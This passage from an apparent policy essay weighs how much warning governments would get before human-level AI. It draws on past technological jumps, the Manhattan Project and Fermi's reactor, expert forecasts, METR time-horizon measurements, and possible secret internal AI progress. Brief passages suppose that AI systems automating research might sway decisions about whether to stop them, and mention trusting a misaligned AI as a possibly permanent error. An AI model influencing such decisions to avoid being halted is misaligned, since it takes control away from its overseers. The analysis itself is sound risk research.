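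The third jump, in superconductors, was harder for specialists to foresee. These materials carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 degrees Celsius over absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a new kind of superconductor that worked at about that limit, and a year later a related material worked at over 90 degrees, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before.

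Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a government that has just seen a jump in AI should expect the next advances to come faster too, leaving it less time to catch up.

### How rare large jumps are

When AI Impacts had verified only about five cases, it described jumps of more than ten years' progress as rare on measures that people naturally care about. After a larger search, Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". The trends were collected to find such jumps, but about two-thirds had no large, robust one, and only 1.4 percent of new records produced one.

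Jumps were also more common in less important measures. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. As a possible explanation, AI Impacts suggests that if a gun that fired slightly faster bullets were worth a hundred times as much, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much on making it. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money would not. Famous innovations did not necessarily cause large jumps. Penicillin caused no jump in the American trend for deaths from syphilis, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin was a jump of only 10 to 25 years.

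Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years in an average trend, which gives a 1 percent chance in any decade. But these jumps also accounted for 14 percent of an average trend's total progress. For example, if a technology improves by one unit a year for 860 years and by 140 units in a single jump, only one year in about 860 contains a jump, but that jump covers 14 percent of the levels of performance between start and finish. If human-level AI is simply one level on a long curve, 14 percent is the better starting estimate of the chance that a large jump will take AI past that level.

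That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an online post, instead examines 50 technologies that its author considered roughly a random sample. Between 4 and 12 of them (8 to 24 percent) had a big jump at some point in their history, compared with 32 percent of AI Impacts' trends. Selection would be expected to produce a gap in this direction, but the two figures use different definitions, so the gap does not measure its effect exactly.

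The choice of curve can matter even more. AI Impacts normally assumed that trends would continue linearly or exponentially. With those curves, the largest ships of the British Royal Navy show 11 jumps in tonnage and 6 in displacement between 1637 and 1876. With a hyperbola, a curve whose growth keeps speeding up until it becomes vertical, none of these jumps is as much as ten years ahead of the trend. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship of the 1850s, goes from about 400 years ahead to 11 or 13.

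The hyperbola fits well in hindsight, but it would have been a poor forecast because it implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. An accelerating curve fitted to AI progress can likewise describe the past accurately and still fail soon afterwards.

### The jump in explosive power

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of sudden progress, whichever curve is fitted to the earlier trend. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about seven thousand years of progress at the previous pace if earlier progress was exponential, and over three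 thousand years under the other curves tested.

Early atomic bombs were not clearly better value than conventional explosives. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including a share of the development costs, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. But what mattered most to governments was that a single aircraft could now destroy a city, which cost per ton does not measure.

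Physics explains part of the jump. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and there was nothing in between to develop first. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an online discussion, includes a dispute about whether this is enough to explain the suddenness, since the United States also had to learn to produce uranium and plutonium on a large scale. It did this through the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the jump may have led to the high spending, because once physicists could see that only a huge programme would produce a weapon, spending a little each year made no sense.

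### From "moonshine" to Hiroshima

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". His reason was that experiments at the time used far more energy than they released. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and soon thought of a way around the problem. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike other nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard did not know which element would behave like this. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret.

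In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. The news reached physicists in other countries within weeks, but they disagreed about what it meant. Leo Szilard later recalled that Enrico Fermi, who later led the construction of the first reactor, put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent.

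| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Szilard thinks of a chain reaction | Szilard, later a few colleagues and British officials |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | Physicists worldwide within weeks |
| December 1942 | Fermi's team starts the first reactor | Project scientists and senior officials |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Everyone |
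| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb | Soviet leaders, and the American government within weeks |

A physicist who took fission seriously in early 1939 had more than six years' warning of the first atomic bomb, while most of the public had none. Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945 and received his first full briefing on the project on 25 April, 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

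### Decisions made in a hurry

The war hurried the building of the first nuclear reactor. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wanted it outside Chicago, but construction of its building fell behind. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton instead let the team build the reactor in the city, under the stands of a university sports ground. Compton later explained that he didn't ask the university's president because the president would have had to refuse. The reactor had no concrete containment building.

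Officials deliberated before using the bomb, but only for a few weeks. A committee of senior advisers first met in May 1945, and on 1 June it recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning. Ten days later, a group of Chicago scientists argued in the Franck Report for a demonstration first and predicted an arms race. Four leading physicists, when consulted, said they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

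The first test of an atomic bomb took place on 16 July 1945, and the attack on Hiroshima followed 21 days later. An order of 25 July told the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the second attack needed no new decision by President Truman. Commanders brought it forward from 11 to 9 August because they expected bad weather, which left the Japanese government only three days to respond to the first attack. On 10 August Truman forbade further use of atomic bombs without his express approval.

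The officials in charge had known about the project for years, so surprise cannot explain all of this haste. They had focused on building the weapon and winning the war, and had given much less attention to what would follow. This gives little support to the idea that warning alone produces preparation. It fits better with the view that people use warning time for whatever already seems most urgent.

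### Preparing for the arms race

A few people thought ahead about the atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about international control before anyone used the bomb. Both leaders rejected the idea in September. That month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, warned that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years.

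After the Second World War, an American committee proposed an international authority that would own or control the most dangerous nuclear materials and plants. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working, but the Soviet government wanted the weapons banned first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it never took effect.

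The talks failed mainly because each government thought the other's proposal would leave it exposed. There was time to keep negotiating, since the American monopoly lasted more than two and a half years after the commission voted, but another year of talks would not have removed that fear. The timing of the offer may still have mattered. The United States made it after winning the race to the bomb, when it had less reason to compromise and Stalin had more reason to want a bomb of his own. Bohr's proposal would have started the talks earlier, though nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted any terms.

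The Soviet test on 29 August 1949 came four years and six weeks after the first American one, close to the upper end of Bush and Conant's range. Yet in July 1949 the CIA had judged that mid-1953 was the most likely date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. Being surprised once had not made American intelligence much better at anticipating a rival, even though the whole world knew by then that such bombs worked. Five months after the Soviet test, Truman announced work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, although a committee of scientific advisers had opposed a crash programme.

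### What secrecy did

In early 1939 Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions. A French group refused and published that spring, but by 1940 American scientists were withholding important results. One was Fermi's finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists obtained a misleading result for graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

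In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He took this as a sign that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies supplied much more information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design.

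Secrecy about the atomic bomb worked badly against the Soviet Union, the rival that American leaders worried about most after the war. It was far more effective at hiding the bomb from Congress, the public and, until April 1945, Harry Truman, who would decide whether to use it. This suggests that a secret AI programme could give legislators and regulators less warning without giving a company or country a secure lead. But even temporary secrecy may have been useful if it delayed Germany at all, because the consequences of failure were greatest during the war.

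### The first reactor as a model of a threshold

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, uses the first nuclear reactor to show how small, regular steps can produce an abrupt change. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The number k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite in layers, and Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

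On 2 December 1942 the team drew a neutron-absorbing control rod out of the finished pile a little at a time. After each early step, the radiation rose and then levelled off. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It did, with k at 1.0006.

One more step mattered so much because it took k past 1. If k is below 1, each chain of splits eventually dies out, and a chain that starts with one split contains 1 + k + k² + … splits, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). That is 10 splits at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and about 1,700 at k = 0.9994. Once k exceeds 1, the sum has no limit. At k = 1.0006, the reaction doubles about every 1,155 generations, which took two minutes in Fermi's reactor. Yudkowsky says the run lasted 28 minutes, which is enough for 14 doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

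People could control the reaction only because it grew slowly. A small share of neutrons emerge some time after an atom splits, and with k at 1.0006 the chain reaction could not sustain itself without them. If k had risen about 0.65 percent further, the neutrons released immediately would have been enough to sustain it, and it could have grown faster than anyone could respond. Fermi knew this and kept k well below that level.

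In AI development, the strength of the feedback loop in the growth models corresponds to k, and an improvement no larger than the one before could raise it above 1. The analogy shows that steady inputs do not guarantee steady results, but not whether AI research has such a threshold, how close it is, or how fast progress would be beyond it.

Yudkowsky accepts that the comparison with a reactor is limited, because a reactor repeats the same reaction while an AI system must keep finding new improvements. He therefore doesn't expect an AI's growth to be a smooth exponential that anyone could calculate beforehand. A commenter on the essay objected that Fermi had a precise physical model and tested its predictions, while Yudkowsky had not produced such a model for AI. Published models of the feedback loop now exist, but their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

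The two processes also differ in what people can adjust. Fermi changed k by moving a rod, which the neutrons could not influence. In an intelligence explosion, the AI systems doing the research would change how productive further research was, and they might also influence decisions about whether to stop.

Another common mistake is to confuse the reactor's threshold with the jump in explosive power. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that chemical explosives also rely on chain reactions, so chain reactions cannot explain the jump. It came from moving to a far more powerful source of energy, and she sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Even if nuclear weapons had grown gradually stronger between the discovery of fission and 1945, those years would still have contained about a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

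*If Anyone Builds It* argues that the reactor experiment had few visible precautions but avoided disaster because Fermi understood the physics, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well. But in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released three times the expected energy because its designers, who also understood the physics well, had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Fermi might have met a similar surprise, so his success is evidence that understanding helps but does not show how much is enough.

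### Where the historical comparison breaks down

Analysts can use AI Impacts' figures as a starting probability for a jump, then raise or lower it using evidence about AI itself. The investigation's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, contained no jump of ten years or more. However, two trends are a very small sample, and the image-recognition record covered only three annual competitions.

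Fission provides a detailed record of how institutions behaved in one case. Knowledge stayed with a small group, the government had no agreed plan for the aftermath, and talks on controlling the weapon failed once one side had it. These are good reasons to expect similar problems with AI, but they are not enough to estimate how likely those problems are. Writers choose fission because it was dramatic, and the weapon was developed during a world war, when leaders accepted risks they might have refused in peacetime.

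No earlier technology was an agent more capable than people. Steamships, telegraphs and bombs changed which humans had power, but humans still made the decisions. There is therefore little historical evidence for the argument's fourth premise, that some errors are permanent, when the error is trusting a misaligned AI. Because a bomb in storage does nothing until someone uses it, Truman could halt the atomic bombing with a single order on 10 August 1945.

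## Forecasts and surveys: would the arrival be a surprise?

The bombing of Hiroshima surprised most of the world, but not the physicists who had built the bomb. Human-level AI could also surprise some groups and not others, so it matters whether the people who have to act would be among those surprised. Forecasts and surveys give separate figures for AI researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. They provide less information about governments, because the organisers question policy researchers rather than ministers.

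### How past forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

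The tournament had 172 questions, so a few unlikely events were bound to happen. But forecasters also underestimated progress on three other AI tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, which is harder to attribute to chance. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports these results and a newer case. In late 2025, the institute's median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

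A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33 percent meant five solved. Earlier models had together already solved three of those, so GPT-5.2 added only two.

The same thing nearly happened again in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

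Some forecasts have expected progress too soon. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a "weakly general" AI has moved later, to August 2028 as of July 2026. Events have also moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In it, AI starts 2027 doing research tasks under human direction and is superintelligent by the end of the year.

Experts could also underestimate how soon AI will pass tests and still be right about when human-level AI will arrive, since a high test score often doesn't translate into useful work. The record therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that AI will probably pass particular tests sooner than the typical expert expects.

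### When people expect human-level AI

Published dates run from the late 2020s to the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

| Who, and when they answered | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI companies, early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | Within one to four years |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A "weakly general" system that passes a fixed set of tests | 2028 |
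| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A general system that passes a harder set, including robotics | 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

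Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The institute also asked for the date by which most of its panel would agree that such a system exists. That date could be well after the system arrives.

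The dates 2047 and 2050 apply only if the panel reaches that agreement before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Assuming it does, experts gave a 25 percent chance that it will happen by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80 percent gives rough overall chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. An expert with these views would be surprised if AGI arrived in 2035 but could hardly call it unthinkable.

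The way a survey asks about human-level AI can shift the forecast by decades. In a survey of 352 AI researchers published in 2017, one group estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 44 years. Another group was asked about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 121 years. The second group had first estimated when several specific jobs would be automated, which may have pushed their final answer later.

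Forecast dates also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast in 2023 was 2047, 13 years earlier than the answer to the same question in 2022. In 2022, someone relying on these surveys would have expected 38 years to prepare, and a year later only 24. The forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier over the same period.

### Why someone will be surprised on any date

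If AGI arrives in 2029, many company leaders will have been roughly right, and it will have come about two decades earlier than the typical expert on the institute's panel expected. If it arrives in 2050, as the experts predicted, the company leaders will have been wrong for more than 20 years. People might have stopped listening to them, so even a late arrival could catch a government unprepared.

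*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so persuading everyone to accept a common forecast would not remove it. The paper also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what leaders of AI companies were warning about.

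The public appears likely to be the most surprised. In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. Since the previous summer, experts and superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, while the public's estimates had hardly changed.

A government could have a good forecast and still be unprepared. Decision-makers have historically made little use of forecasts, according to Sarma and colleagues. One reason they give is that an official cannot tell from a probability alone what difference a particular action would make.

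### What experts disagree about

More facts about today's AI would probably not bring the forecast dates for human-level AI closer together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to split the arguments that guests made about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026 into facts, forecasts, definitions, values and claims about cause and effect. They then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their arguments first conflicted.

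In the debate over whether AI threatens human survival, forecasts made up about 11 percent of the statements but 26 percent of the underlying disagreements. Claims about cause and effect also made up a larger share of the disagreements (40 percent) than of the statements (29 percent). Claims about present facts made up 39 percent of the statements but only 19 percent of the disagreements.

One pair of guests disagreed directly about the speed of AI progress. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with each breakthrough spreading quickly through the industry. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, expects systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves. Koçak and colleagues traced four of the pair's other disagreements to whether capability would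 arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and language models did the sorting, though human reviewers checked some of their work. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. The clearest evidence of how fast a takeoff will be is the takeoff itself, so waiting for evidence to settle this dispute could easily take longer than the warning time.

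### The argument that no alarm will sound

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that there would be no unmistakable sign that human-level AI was near. Governments might plan to wait for such a sign if experts cannot agree on a date. Yudkowsky began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students reacted 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

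Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. Each person stays calm while watching the others, who are doing the same. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm bell, which is usually a false alarm, yet people walk out when the bell rings. They know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected that people could always argue about the signs of approaching AGI, as they can about smoke.

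One reason experts would be slow to recognise the signs, he added, is that they judge the distance to AGI partly by how hard their work feels. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because companies do not pay experts to do what has become easy. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Progress also depends on the people who know most, so someone with average knowledge of the field may see no route to AGI while a leading team is already finishing it.

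At a conference, most members of a panel of prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said AI would not score 80 or 90 percent on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60 percent, and a few months later a new method reached about 70.

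A commenter on the essay showed that even a perfectly rational forecaster can have no warning. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. On average this takes 20 rolls, and the expected number remaining is still 20 however many rolls have failed, even just before the 1 appears. If AGI depends on a single insight that could come at any time, "decades away" could be a reasonable forecast the day before it arrives. The comparison is weaker if AGI comes from steady improvement, because then people can measure progress.

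### Testing the argument against 2026

Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI research groups to go on mocking these fears until the end. By September 2026 several were voicing such fears themselves. Amodei had published his call to pace AI development, and the paper by Chan and colleagues carried the names of OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected academics. This must have made it much less embarrassing to worry in public.

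It did not produce agreement the way a fire alarm does. Chan and colleagues themselves wrote that much uncertainty remained and asked for "serious further attention" to the possibility. Some press coverage of Christiano's lectures that autumn still questioned the motives of safety organisations. The expert panel's median of 2050 dates from the spring, so it cannot show whether the September warnings changed anyone's mind.

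An example in Yudkowsky's essay supports his point that signs of approaching AGI would be open to dispute. He imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI saying that no AI was writing computer science papers. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system has now generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. People still disagree about how near AGI is.

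Yudkowsky's standard is also very hard to meet. He counts only a sign that everyone recognises and accepts, so one that convinced only some people would not refute him. A legislature needs only a majority, so a warning that convinced most of its members might be enough. Yudkowsky doubts this too, because he thinks institutions that ignored a distant danger are unlikely to become competent when a nearer one appears.

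Another commenter suggested that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to, so a society could practise responding to a sign it had chosen in advance. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments reassess their plans when AI either completes several-week software projects on its own or does more than half of AI research. A forecaster in a 2026 interview study said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. A precise threshold is easy to check, but AI could meet it harmlessly or become dangerous without meeting it.

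### A measure that ran out of tasks

The first trigger depends on measuring how long a task AI can complete. METR publishes the best-known measure of this, the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it can be expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI runs. AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it completes.

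METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a model's time horizon is calculated. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on the tasks, typically six times each, and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

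The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Unlike the rolling die, a steady trend like this lets people see a threshold coming. They can still be surprised, since people tend to misjudge exponential growth.

On 8 May 2026, METR added the Mythos preview to its chart and posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Calculating a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model often fails. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. Once a model completes most of those, hardly any data remain to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent.

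Adding longer tasks takes a great deal of work. If three experts each spend four working weeks on a 160-hour task, METR has to pay for 480 hours of work to time that one task. With its existing tasks, METR can barely distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 160-hour one. That tenfold difference is a little over three doublings, which is nearly two years of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months, or just over one year if it doubles every four. A government waiting for AI to complete projects of several weeks could fail to notice when it becomes able to.

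The higher standard of 80 percent success remains measurable for longer, because models reach it only on shorter tasks. The Mythos preview's result at that standard, 3 hours 6 minutes, was well within the range of METR's tasks. A planner could switch to that measure until its results also exceed that range.

The measure is imprecise even within its range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that errors in the human times could make the leading models' 50 percent horizons about 30 percent too high, with a plausible range from no error to 60 percent. If horizons double every seven months, cutting one by 60 percent would set it back about nine months. This matters less than the limit on task length, because it shifts the date by months and leaves the trend visible.

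*How to game the METR plot* also points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which is where the best models were in 2025. The subjects of the tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar work, even by accident. A reply to the post notes that the case for exponential progress also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data.

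The horizon also applies mainly to software, machine learning and computer security. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and operating a computer screen. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Someone who watched AI fail at everyday tasks could easily expect human-level AI much later than someone who watched it write software.

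People also interpret the same measurement differently, and they still dispute whether such results would mean an economic transformation or something much smaller. Against this background, METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI automated AI research.

METR publishes a model's horizon only when the model is public, and it has not measured every important release. Outsiders therefore cannot use its chart to learn about systems that companies have not yet released.

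### Researchers inside and outside the companies

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would withhold such systems. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

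Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This result cannot be generalized to the whole field, because Field and colleagues recruited people who had written about self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects, and found ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Those who accepted were also probably more interested in the subject than the 157 who did not take part.

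Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas. Company researchers said their managers encouraged discussion of an intelligence explosion, but one academic said that raising it could get a person derided as a crackpot. The academics resemble the people in the smoke-filled room experiment who tried to look calm in front of others.

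Neither company researchers nor academics are impartial. Company researchers see new systems first, and one recalled that earlier arguments about AI's limits had often turned out to be false. But strong believers in AI are more likely to join these companies, which gain from investors' excitement. Academics remember decades of broken promises in AI, and their profession rewards criticism. If the company researchers are right, governments that rely mainly on academic advice would find out late.

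According to the study's summary, 17 of the 25 expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments. The share is lower in the detailed results. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed whether companies would release systems able to do AI research, half expected them to stay internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend. The first figure may be higher because it includes government use and partial restriction. Internal use was the most common expectation on either count.

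The most common reason, which 12 people mentioned, was that releasing such a system would help competitors. Ten cited limited computing power, since a company cannot use its machines for research while renting them out. One suggested that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. A company could also sell a smaller, cheaper model trained to imitate its best one. The public would then see new products regularly but not the most capable system.

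### How hidden progress looks sudden

Suppose a company releases a model with a 16-hour horizon and then keeps its better models private for a year. Outsiders know that horizons have been doubling every four months, so they expect three doublings, to 128 hours, or about three working weeks. Inside the company, AI has taken over much of the research and the horizon has been doubling every two months. After six doublings it reaches 1,024 hours, or about half a working year.

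When the company finally reveals the system, outsiders see it complete tasks eight times as long as they expected, though the company's employees have seen only six ordinary steps. The gap is three doublings, or one extra year of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts would not have counted that as a discontinuity, since its threshold was ten years of progress. But losing that year would be serious for a government that needed it to train inspectors.

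Secrecy causes only part of this surprise. If the hidden progress had continued at the old rate, outsiders who projected the trend would have predicted the result correctly. They go wrong when progress speeds up in secret, or when they assume that progress has stopped because nothing has been released. Automated research makes a hidden speedup more likely, because the systems most worth hiding are the ones that speed up further progress.

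Shorter delays are already normal. OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it. Outsiders learn little during such delays from companies' voluntary reports on automated research, which Chan and colleagues call incomplete and uneven.

Several pressures make it hard to keep such systems secret for long. Ten of the people Field and colleagues interviewed thought companies would have to release their systems to earn revenue and satisfy investors. One, who had founded a startup, said other researchers overestimated the chance of secrecy because the laboratories need to raise billions of dollars every year. Seven expected governments to step in, and three thought staff changing jobs, espionage or parallel discoveries would spread the knowledge anyway.

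A forecaster in the study said that extensive internal-only use of very advanced systems would be a sign of a fast takeoff, much as Flyorov took the missing papers on fission as a sign of secret work. But a company may also withhold a model because it is unsafe, too expensive to run or disappointing, and these cases look the same from outside.

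## Experiments and exercises: how people decide when change is fast

Even people with accurate figures on AI progress can misjudge where it is heading, because people tend to extend an accelerating series as if it were nearly a straight line. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years, a 64-fold increase. Many people asked to guess the increase would name a much smaller number.

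### Misreading an accelerating curve

In the classic 1975 study *Misperception of exponential growth*, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponential series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. Someone who kept adding the latest increase, 93, would get only 613. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help.

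Later researchers found the same bias when they paid people for accurate answers, and even among people with more mathematical skill, according to *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020). The people who know least about exponential growth tend to be especially confident in their forecasts.

Lammers and colleagues ran three studies in the second half of March 2020, when coronavirus cases in the United States were rising quickly. They recruited Americans online and let each person take part only once. In the first study, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7 percent. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants had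 not simply assumed that the outbreak was small.

In the second study, a randomly chosen group first read a three-sentence warning that American cases were doubling every three days and that people often forget that the spread speeds up. This group's guesses about the past week curved upwards more than those of people who had read nothing, though they still fell short of the real curve. It also expressed more support for social distancing.

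In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number of cases 15 days later. Some gave only the final figure. Others first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173 percent higher. The intermediate guesses led people to apply the doublings one at a time. Participants who made these guesses also gave more support to distancing and a lockdown.

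The effect on opinions is less certain than the effect on the estimates. If the corrections had made no difference to support, chance alone would have produced gaps as large as these about 2 percent of the time. Lammers and colleagues asked people what they supported but did not track what they later did. A higher estimate was also not necessarily a better forecast, because five doublings would have multiplied cases by 32, but growth soon slowed.

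The third study suggests that a briefing on AI should work through the doublings instead of only stating the doubling time. An official told only that task lengths double every four months may expect a modest improvement over the next year, but three doublings in that time would make them eight times as long.

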